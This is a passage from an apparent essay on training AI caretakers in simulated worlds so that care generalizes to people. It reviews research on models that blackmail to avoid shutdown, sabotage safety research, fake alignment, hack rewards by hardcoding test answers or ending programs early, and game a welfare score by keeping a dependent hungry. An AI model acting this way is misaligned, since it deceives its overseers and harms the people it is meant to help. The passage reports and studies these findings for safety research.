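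More varied training can help. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent became much better at going for the coin. A designer could similarly include a few runs in which the den is empty or the meter is wrong. But slight variation may not be enough. When Langosco and colleagues moved the reward in a maze, a piece of cheese, around within one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. The researchers also knew the coin's only misleading feature, its position, while the designer of a caretaking world would have to think of every row in the table and any that are missing from it.

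Looking inside an agent's network may not settle which goal the agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. This complicates the forum proposal to find the part of a caretaker's network that produces care and direct it at humans, since different parts may have learned different things.

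### Good conduct that stays near its examples

The clearest evidence that good behaviour can fail to spread beyond the situations used in training comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people. In 2025, researchers put AI models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they could avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, and some models blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's response in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured misconduct in three scenarios that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

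The researchers first generated many scenarios that closely copied the structure of the tests, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take the unethical option. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. When generating the new responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and work openly within society's rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had ignored the temptation. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

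The most efficient training data put the user, rather than the AI, in a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the model for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of thoughtful answers worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Training examples | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, right conduct | 15% |
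| Near-copies, right conduct with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, almost three times as much | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, where training on near-copies was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

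The advice worked much better for training after a final rewrite. Claude first drafted a dilemma, improved it, and answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Skipping the improvement to the dilemma made no clear difference. When the answer wasn't rewritten, misconduct was 19%, only slightly below the untrained model's 22%. Those first answers had already been written to follow the constitution, so reasonable advice was not enough to reduce misconduct by much.

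Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their experiments support this but do not fully separate the two effects, because rewriting an answer can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. The researchers had also turned off the model's private reasoning, so the "reasons" were explanations in its visible answers.

For a caretaker, the equivalent of the first data set would be thousands of recorded deliveries. These show that the caretaker fed the dependent, but not what it would have considered if feeding had been the wrong choice. A language model could also advise simulated carers, such as a night nurse who could finish early by skipping a check on a patient who never complains. That might teach the model more about care than another thousand deliveries, but nobody in the Anthropic experiments trained a model to look after anyone.

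Training a model on documents about good conduct may not improve its own conduct at all. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared a model trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose well with another trained on the same number in which AIs chose badly. Both then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, as expected, but the differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks. On a test of sustained concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

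Anthropic had more success with training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, which may explain some of the difference. Their later training also differed, with OpenAI's rewarding correct answers to technical problems and Anthropic's specifically rewarding harmless behaviour. A caretaker that is no longer rewarded for care would be closer to the position of OpenAI's models.

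It helps to ask how far a test is from the training, and in what direction. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognising one with four. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is much harder, although both forks are new to the network. If the dependents in training mostly needed berries, one that needs water is like the four-tined fork. A person who understands the situation better than the caretaker and refuses its help is much further from the training.

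Even variety that seems irrelevant can help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to training conversations where the tools were no use, and varied the background instructions more. The model's conduct in the three test scenarios then improved faster. Designers of a caretaking world might similarly vary the landscape, the caretaker's other job and the dependents' appearance, even when none of this affects what the dependents need.

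### The same behaviour for different reasons

A designer might also influence what a model learns from its examples by explaining them first. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an AI would prefer certain cheeses. In the first copy's documents, the AI valued affordable things, and in the second's, it valued American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

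The same method reduced serious misconduct. Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why a model should not do harm to protect itself or its goals. They trained models on documents about the specification, then on ordinary conversations that followed it. In tests like Anthropic's workplace scenarios, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on either the documents or the conversations alone was far less effective.

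Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved behaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. This difference could matter for a caretaker, which might twist "keep the dependent safe" into a reason to lock the dependent in.

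Data from a caretaking world would be at least as ambiguous as the cheese conversations. Suppose one model reads that AI caretakers feed dependents because the dependents' lives matter and they cannot feed themselves, while another reads that caretakers do it because a living dependent keeps the operator's metrics high. Both then train on the same food deliveries. If the cheese result carries over, the first model would be more likely to help a stranger whose survival nobody is measuring, but a developer who looked only at the deliveries could not tell which model they had.

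Later experiments suggest that this effect is weaker than the original experiment indicated. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations or made it more pro-American by themselves. To find out, they measured how much the conversations shifted each model's values after it had been trained on the documents, then subtracted the shift the conversations caused in a model that had not. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely so and five showed no clear effect. Llama, the model that Li and colleagues had used, showed an effect for American values but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so individual results are uncertain.

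Baines and colleagues also built a test that resembles the caretaker's choice between care and reward. A model assigns ships' crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so only the earlier text favored the charter. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

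The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often when the fair choice was more expensive. In conversation, it could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

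In the berry field, almost every example might show the caretaker feeding a hungry dependent, but a recording error in one run out of fifty could make neglect look correct. These experiments suggest that a few such examples could outweigh a lot of reading about why care matters, because only they show what to do when care and reward conflict. The designer could use the same sensitivity to teach care by adding clear examples in which the caretaker gives up reward to help.

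A more realistic test gave a less bleak result. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' work on workplace misconduct and made 2% of the conversations contradict the specification. Misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in a model that had read the documents, compared with 65% in one that had not. The documents partly protected the model against the bad examples.

Explanations were also a poor substitute for examples of the specific kind of help being taught. The charter had seven deciding rules, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% of the time if it had not. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. An agent may therefore learn little from reading that a good caretaker respects a dependent's wishes if it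 has never seen an example.

### When a bad lesson spreads

The effects of narrow training can also spread much further than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first clear case of emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 the researchers had fixed in advance.

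The intention behind the code seemed to matter. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that a model learns from its examples what sort of character would write them. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, but one that writes the same code to help a teacher probably isn't.

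*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence for this explanation. It describes a pattern of internal activity that existed in a model before the bad training and seemed to represent such a character. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

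Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance. These results are encouraging for developers of small models, but the caretaker proposal is about systems more capable than any the paper tested.

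Training examples can teach the wrong lesson even when they look harmless. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines cases in which a narrow stance that the developer chose deliberately grows into a broad ideology that the developer did not want. Training in a caretaking world could have a similar side effect. If every weaker agent is helpless and the caretaker makes every decision, a language model might learn to treat weaker beings as unable to judge their own interests. It could then be kind to people and still overrule them. That lesson would be less likely if the world included dependents that know things the caretaker doesn't and are sometimes right to refuse help.

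Cheating can spread too, and this matters most for simulated worlds because a model can start cheating without being shown any bad examples. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to have good values to avoid being changed.

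In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive users, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a human colleague. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, this willingness did not increase.

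Learning to cheat may also make a model more eager to please. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a model trained to exploit the scoring of code became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery. In both behaviors, the model serves whoever or whatever gives the score, as does the caretaker that has learned to obey its scorer.

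### A welfare score that can be gamed

An agent can easily learn to cheat in a caretaking world, because its reward depends on a number that stands for a dependent's welfare. Suppose the designer measures a dependent's hunger as the square of the number of ticks since it last ate, and rewards the caretaker for the hunger each meal relieves. Over 1,000 ticks, a caretaker that delivers a berry every ten ticks earns 100 × 10² = 10,000 points. One that delivers a berry every twenty ticks, when the dependent is about to starve, makes half as many deliveries but earns 50 × 20² = 20,000 points. The caretaker can therefore double its reward by keeping its dependent hungry.

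This fault is easy to fix by also taking points away as hunger grows, as Yoshida and Man did, but there are many others. A caretaker might feed the dependent only just before each reading, replace a sick dependent with a healthy one, or change the meter. Balogh's caretakers learned to hide requests when their training relied on reports. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such problems partly to reducing complex human values to a simple score, which loses information and leaves gaps to exploit. Welfare is harder to check than code because no test suite can establish that somebody is well.

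Designers are unlikely to find all the faults in a training environment in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose developers audited their environments beforehand but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, while others closed loopholes, such as a correct solution left in a project's file history. The developers found that the environments were really tested when increasingly capable agents tried to maximise their reward.

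If a small game-playing network found such a loophole, the damage would probably stay in the game, because the network has no broader concept of cheating. A language model has one, so the damage could spread further. The experiments on how cheating spreads used programming tasks, so we can only guess what would happen in a caretaking world. But a model that earns points while its dependent goes hungry is cheating at someone's expense, which seems at least as likely to teach it a bad character as cheating on a programming test. The world would then train the opposite of care, and the model's tendency to generalize, which the proposal relies on, would make things worse. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in a world that encourages it.

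One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable in this exercise, so that cheating doesn't suggest a bad character. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given such instructions still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Other researchers found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, through 56,000 documents that presented it as a useful way to find faults. The model's statements about cheating became favorable, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been given the documents.

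Inoculation prompting would be awkward in a caretaking world because the designer would have to tell the caretaker that it is allowed to raise the welfare score without helping the dependent, while trying to teach it that the dependent's welfare matters. That might limit the damage from a loophole, but the caretaker would get no practice in caring on the runs where it used one.

Adding good examples to training may only hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip. Models trained on insecure code could also appear well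 behaved after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, then misbehave when a question asked for an answer formatted as code. Inoculation prompting left similar triggers, including harmless instructions that resembled those used in training.

A developer who finds that a caretaker has been gaming its welfare score should therefore test it after further training in situations that share features with the environment where it cheated, rather than rely on general questions. For example, the developer could put the model in charge of a care home's records, give it a target for residents' well-being scores, and see whether it looks after the residents or edits the scores.

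## Whom a trained caretaker would care about

A caretaker that truly cares, rather than gaming a score, still has to care about someone in particular. The berry field doesn't raise the question of whom, because it has only one being to look after. That dependent is weak, it is software like the caretaker, the designer has put it in the caretaker's charge, and the simulation presents it as hungry. The caretaker's concern could have attached to any of these features. Once humans are involved, different beings have different features from this list, so whom the caretaker cares about matters most at the fourth step, from simulated dependents to people.

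### One battery and two claimants

Suppose a caretaker controls a building's backup battery during a blackout. The battery can run only one of two machines until morning. One is a basement computer running a simulated dependent that the caretaker has looked after for years and that nobody can restore if the computer shuts down. The other supplies oxygen to a tenant the caretaker has never dealt with. The dependent can do nothing to get power except ask for it. The tenant can phone for an ambulance, but it may come too late.

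Most people would choose the tenant at once. The caretaker's choice depends on what its care responds to. The table also covers two variations. In one, the tenant is asleep and can't phone. In the other, the tenant is this caretaker's responsibility and the dependent is another caretaker's.

| What care follows | Original case | Tenant asleep | Tenant in its charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Dependent | Tenant | Dependent |
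| Similarity to the caretaker | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| Being in its charge | Dependent | Dependent | Tenant |
| Capacity to suffer | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

In the original case, the caretaker saves the tenant only if its care is based on the capacity to suffer and it believes that people can suffer and the simulated dependent can't. A designer who gave the dependent convincing cries of pain might undermine that belief. A caretaker whose care is based on similarity never saves the tenant, and it could protect another AI system from people trying to correct that system or switch it off.

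A designer could find out which row describes the caretaker by adding weak agents to the berry field that look nothing like it, or hungry strangers that are another agent's responsibility. The capacity to suffer is harder to separate from the rest, because nobody knows how to build a simulated agent that certainly suffers, and there would be good reason not to build one. A language model has at least been trained on text about people suffering, while a small game-playing network has no way to learn that they do.

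### What a parent's care attaches to

Parental care in animals has a similar gap between what produced it and what the animals end up caring for. Biologists explain much of this care by kin selection, in which genes spread because their carriers help relatives. Hamilton's rule describes when this happens. A child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting any particular rare gene from its mother, so for kin selection to favor her care, the child must gain more than twice what she loses, counted in expected offspring. A first cousin has a one-in-eight chance of carrying the gene, so the cousin must gain more than eight times what she loses.

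Any two people are about 99.9% genetically identical, so these fractions can seem odd. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* explains that the 50% figure for siblings refers only to the 0.1% of genes that vary, and leaves open whether the shared genes also encourage altruism. The usual account is that they don't, because a gene everybody already carries can't become more common.

Animals can't read one another's genes, so they rely on cues to kinship, such as whether a chick is in their nest. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. *The evolution of the human healthcare system* treats such cases as failures to tell kin from non-kin, not as a system of care for strangers. Selection favoured birds that fed their own young, but the birds acquired a tendency to feed whatever was in the nest, much as the CoinRun agent acquired a tendency to run right.

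How widely care extends depends on the cue that triggers it. It is very hard to get a ewe to adopt an orphaned lamb, according to *Creating a Compassionate World*. In rats and mice, by contrast, the brain circuits for retrieving helpless young can also lead animals with no young of their own, even males, to protect unrelated pups once they are used to them, as *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes. *The evolution of the human healthcare system* calls humans the only species with a specialised system for looking after unrelated strangers, and describes the evolution of such a burdensome habit as puzzling. The habit may have begun as a by-product of care for kin, and the caretaker proposal is meant to reproduce roughly that process.

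The psychologist Daniel Batson also traces concern for strangers to parental care. If that is right, people should feel more for a stranger who resembles a child than for one who resembles themselves. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes a test of this. Female students read about a volunteer who helped Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. In otherwise identical stories, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but felt least concern for her.

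| Kayla | Average concern, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Student | 4.25 |
| Child | 5.42 |
| Adult dog | 5.22 |
| Puppy | 4.84 |

The experiment is evidence that similarity isn't the main source of concern. It doesn't show that helplessness is the main source either, because the puppy should then have scored higher than the adult dog. Batson suggests that people see pets of any age as something like children. The student's score is discouraging for humans who might one day depend on an AI, because an AI whose care copied this pattern would feel least for a competent adult. Even so, the student scored above the middle of the scale.

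Frans de Waal, whose capuchin experiment inspired the food-sharing world, disputed part of this in a reply to Batson. He agreed that empathy probably grew out of parental care but thought it works through identification, which comes easily with family and friends and may fail completely with outsiders. He noted that mice become more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if they know that mouse. Batson answered that people can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim without sharing any feeling with them.

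Concern for one person can also spread to a group. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, 1997), participants led to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man became more favourable toward people with AIDS or homeless people in general. A caretaker might similarly extend its concern from one dependent to all beings of that kind. This would help humans only if the caretaker put them in the same category as its simulated dependents.

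### Protecting one's own

Parents protect their children as well as feed them, and protectiveness can make them hostile to outsiders. *We Take Care of Our Own* reports three studies, with 866 participants in total, in which prompting people's caregiving motives increased their bias against other groups when members of those groups seemed threatening. An AI caretaker that responded the same way might defend its simulated dependents against humans who wanted to turn off the simulation.

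Kerry and colleagues (2022) expected people who are more invested in caring for children to prefer socially conservative policies, which at least ostensibly put safety and stability first. In two experiments, with 376 and 1,924 participants, those who engaged strongly with a task that brought childcare to mind became more socially conservative. In surveys of 2,610 people in ten countries, and of 426,444 people in the World Values Survey, both parenthood and the motivation to care for children were associated with social conservatism. Parenthood also accounted for most of the tendency of older people to be more conservative.

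The surveys are large but can't show that parenthood causes the difference. The experiments are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because participants weren't randomly assigned to engage strongly. People who become absorbed in a memory of looking after a child may differ in other ways from people who put little effort into writing about one. Social conservatism is also not the same as caring less about strangers.

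*Does Caring Breed Contempt?* (Hofer, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports a related set of experiments, which found almost no effect of a parental frame of mind on how harshly people judge wrongdoing. In one experiment, participants looked at photographs of abandoned kittens and puppies or of abandoned furniture. In six others, participants wrote about a time they had looked after a small child or about something else, such as a class project. They then rated how wrong various acts were, such as a chef not washing his hands after using the toilet.

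Across the seven experiments, the parental group judged potentially harmful acts 0.06 standard deviations more harshly and harmless but strange acts 0.04 standard deviations less harshly. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than about 0.17 standard deviations in either direction. An eighth study, which compared women approached in public with and without a young child, also found no significant difference.

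Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their usual tenderness and protectiveness toward children also judged harmful acts more harshly. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a settled disposition may affect moral judgement where a passing mood does not, or that some other trait explains both the disposition and the harsher judgements. A trained caretaker would be more like someone with the settled disposition, so the correlation is more relevant here than the result for passing moods, although it can't establish a cause.

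They also cite earlier research in which people with strong parental feelings were harsher toward adults who broke a norm but more lenient toward young children who did the same. If a caretaker learned this pattern along with the tenderness, it would be most forgiving toward whatever it saw as a child, which might not include adult humans.

### Kindness to animals and empathy for people

Humane education programmes teach children to be kind to animals, partly in the hope that they will become kinder to people. These programmes are the closest human counterpart to the caretaker proposal. But the children already live among people and usually care about some of them, which is a large advantage that an AI might not have.

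The best-known positive result comes from Frank Ascione, who ran a year-long programme in 32 primary-school classes in 1992. According to Pocock's *An evaluation of the effectiveness of a pilot humane education intervention programme*, fourth and fifth graders ended the year with more empathy for people than a comparison group that followed the usual curriculum, and the benefit was still present a year later. First and second graders showed no significant difference.

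Pocock tried a much shorter version with 40 boys aged eight and nine in Cape Town. One class had four half-hour lessons about the care and rights of animals, and another had none. Empathy for animals and for people did not rise significantly in either class. This is weak evidence against transfer from animals to people, because the lessons did not significantly raise empathy for animals in the first place. Many of the boys had started close to the top of the animal scale, which left little room to improve. The comparison class also took its first test after the other class had had two lessons.

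A 1981 experiment by Malcarne, which Pocock also describes, is more troubling for the proposal. Some children played an animal in distress, others played a human in distress, and a third group read a story about animals. Those who had played animals were more willing to help animals than the other groups were, and those who had played humans were more willing to help children. Empathy increased in both cases, but it didn't extend beyond the kind of being the children had played. Malcarne didn't test the children beforehand, so the groups may already have differed.

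More recent trials in China are larger. Samuels and Onuoha-Jackson (2023), in *Learning to care*, ran a randomised trial with about 600 first-graders over a school year. Dog Welfare Project's *Teaching Empathy Through Animals* reports that affective empathy scores rose by 0.66 in the children who took the programme and by 0.32 in those who did not. But the programme group started 0.26 lower and finished only 0.07 higher, so some of its extra gain may have been catching up that would have happened anyway. The two groups' cognitive empathy scores were almost identical at the end.

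NAAEE's *Nurturing kindness naturally* reports that, in an earlier study of the same programme in 25 schools, teachers saw a greater improvement in helpful behaviour among children who took it. The teachers would have known which classes had taken part, which could have influenced their ratings. A more basic problem for the question of transfer is that the lessons covered kindness to people as well as to animals, so the children may have become kinder to people because they were taught to be.

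Two other trials gave children contact with a real dependent instead of lessons alone. *Comparing the Effect of Animal-Rearing Education in Japan with Conventional Animal-Assisted Education* describes Maruyama and colleagues' study of 853 pupils, some of whom kept guinea pigs in their classrooms for 11 months. It reports a gain only in the older children's empathy for animals. Younger children gained no empathy for animals or people.

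Researchers randomly assigned 74 primary schools in Northern Ireland to a programme called Roots of Empathy or to a waiting list. A baby and parent visited each participating class every month, and the children learned about the baby's development and then about the feelings of others. At the end of the year, helpful behaviour among children in the programme was 0.20 standard deviations higher than in the waiting-list schools. That gain later disappeared, and the researchers found no effect on empathy at any point. So even when the dependent was a human baby, spending time with it changed the children's behaviour only slightly and briefly.

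Together, the trials give the proposal little support. Ascione's result suggests that teaching children concern for animals can also make them care more about people if the teaching is long and the children are old enough, but the studies in which children looked after something did not find this effect. There is therefore no firm human precedent for the spread of concern from animals to humans that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's results hint at in a language model.

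### Whether kindness depends on human details

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that training among other agents would produce anything people would recognise as kindness. He argues that kind people had more children, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them. An agent could get the same advantages from a record of honesty, or by letting others inspect its reasoning, without caring about anyone.

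Even among agents that come to value what others want, Soares expects large differences. They might vary in how much of another's goals they adopt, how quickly they lose patience, and which kinds of cheating they react to. The way humans care about others depends on our ancestors' surroundings and on how our brains work. For example, people may use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so that imagining somebody's pain is unpleasant in itself. An AI that used separate machinery for the two could go through the same training without developing empathy.

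Soares also worries about what happens when an AI examines its own motives. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Once it notices this, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see or discard that kindness as a quirk. Which it does could depend on a small difference in how it resolves such inconsistencies.

His point about alliances is a weaker objection to a world with dependents than to one with equals. A caretaker rewarded for its dependent's survival has to provide real help, such as bringing berries to the den, because a reputation for honesty won't keep the dependent alive. His other two points apply fully. The reward can require help without determining how the caretaker represents the being it helps, or what it will conclude about its habit of helping when it reflects on it.

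*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* argues that niceness is natural. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that the simulation itself produces a weak drive to give others, even strangers, what they want. On this view, an AI that follows instructions well must also simulate people, so it would already have most of what it needs to be nice. In a discussion of the hypothesis, its author suggested that small changes to the reward might turn an agent that looks after its own well-being into one that looks after others', but said they did not know which changes would work.

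Yoshida and Man's coupling weight is a change of this kind. It was enough in their worlds, but the designers chose whose hunger it applied to. A critic of the hypothesis also objected that a powerful agent could satisfy everybody by changing their preferences to ones that were easy to satisfy. A defender replied that true niceness includes respecting people's wish to let their preferences develop. That definition is reasonable, but an agent would have to learn it in addition to learning to simulate people.

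Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, tries to work out how human social instincts work. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that contains innate drives, which act much like the reward in reinforcement learning. Some of these drives lead to compassion and others to spite. *Social drives 1* argues that reverse-engineering these drives might provide tools for making advanced AI safe.

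In a forum exchange about this approach, one participant observed that human sympathy weakens from people to apes, farm animals and microbes, and argued that if the rule is to be kind to whatever resembles oneself, an AI with the same drives would be kind to other AIs. Another participant replied that people love elephants because they respond to simple innate cues, such as a certain kind of face or way of moving, not because elephants are similar to people. An engineer could substitute any cue, this participant added, even one that made an AI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

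If that is right, the object of care is a separate part that designers can choose, which would greatly help the proposal. But whom the AI cares about would then depend entirely on the detector. An AI that felt compassion for teddy bears would be a serious problem, as the same reply conceded, because the bears' interests would compete with people's. A detector trained on faces might also miss the tenant upstairs, whom the caretaker knows only from readings on a power meter.

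A participant quoted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* argues that humans could manage with an AI that was only kind enough to make a trivial effort for a weak species. If leaving people enough to live well took a billionth of its resources, an AI that gave their welfare a millionth of the weight it gave everything else would have a thousand times as much reason as it needed to do so. The participant explicitly excludes AIs that are spiteful or have strong preferences incompatible with human survival. The argument also doesn't help the tenant, because helping the tenant would take the whole battery and the AI has spent years learning to love the other claimant.

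### Objections to the AI mother

Hinton's critics object to his model of motherhood as well as to his use of it. Boran (2026) argues in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that the model assumes care is feminine and self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré adds in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that the science doesn't support an instinct that switches on at birth. Many women feel no immediate bond with their baby, and attachment often develops over time. A mother of two wrote on an AI-safety forum that her instinct sometimes gives way to exhaustion, and that a maternal instinct that never ends can turn into domination.

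Speaking of parents instead of mothers would remove much of the gendered framing without changing any of the training designs. The criticism of instinct matters more for the method. If human attachment grows through the work of looking after a child, developers should not expect to install it, and letting the caretaker practise care in a simulated world looks like a better model than giving it an instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, objects that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Boran adds that a machine that only simulates caring might stop when its incentives change. This is the difficulty at the second step, and it remains whether or not the machine feels anything.

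Boran thinks the important divide is in power, because a few companies build these systems and choose whom they serve. If a caretaker cares about whoever it is assigned to look after, the company that makes the assignments also decides who receives care.

Another risk is that an AI parent would treat adults as children. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton had warned in Las Vegas that a superintelligent AI could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets. A loving mother has better motives for controlling a child, but an adult controlled in the same way would still lose the right to decide.

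Overprotection can come from real concern combined with a poor understanding of the other person. Batson distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how one would feel in that person's place, and warns that the second can make people lose sight of what the other needs. A caretaker that would hate to be at risk might stop a climber from climbing. But concern can also lead people to help less. Batson describes research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a short-term benefit but could do long-term harm. Participants led to feel empathy for the person in need gave less help.

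### Care that aims at independence

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a better account of caregiving than the one the critics attack. In most theories of cooperation, independent agents trade their interests against one another's. Gopnik writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that a carer instead extends their own interests to include those of the person they care for, without expecting anything back. The carer aims to help someone who can't yet make their own decisions become able to make them. Good teachers and therapists do the same when they help students and patients work out their own goals, including goals the teacher or therapist would not have chosen.

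Gopnik was writing mainly about humans as the carers and AI systems as the children, but the account also works with the roles reversed, and it changes what a caretaker should learn. A caretaker that cares for whatever is weak may choose the right dependent, but it would lose interest once the dependent became capable or, worse, have a reason to keep it weak. On Gopnik's account, the dependent's independence is a success. Adults are a different case because they already have their own goals and don't need raising, so a caretaker would first have to find out what they are trying to do.

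The berry field could include a dependent that can learn to leave the den and feed itself. Suppose teaching it takes the first 200 of the 1,000 ticks, during which the caretaker keeps it fed but stores nothing. In the remaining 800 ticks the caretaker stores 400 berries, compared with 250 if it goes on making deliveries. A caretaker rewarded for stored berries and for the dependent's survival would therefore do better by teaching, while one rewarded for each delivery would get no more reward once the dependent left.

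## Measuring whether humans are better off

The designer of the berry field can tell how the dependent is doing by reading its energy level. People have no such number, so researchers use substitute measures, and a model can score well on these without helping anyone. Suppose a man has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks a chatbot to confirm that this was sensible. If the chatbot agrees, a simulated user in his position may report feeling reassured, and the man may give the answer five stars, but his risk of a stroke has still gone up. The simulated user's score, the man's approval and his health can change independently, and of the three, only his health is part of his welfare.

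### Playing with selfish and prosocial agents

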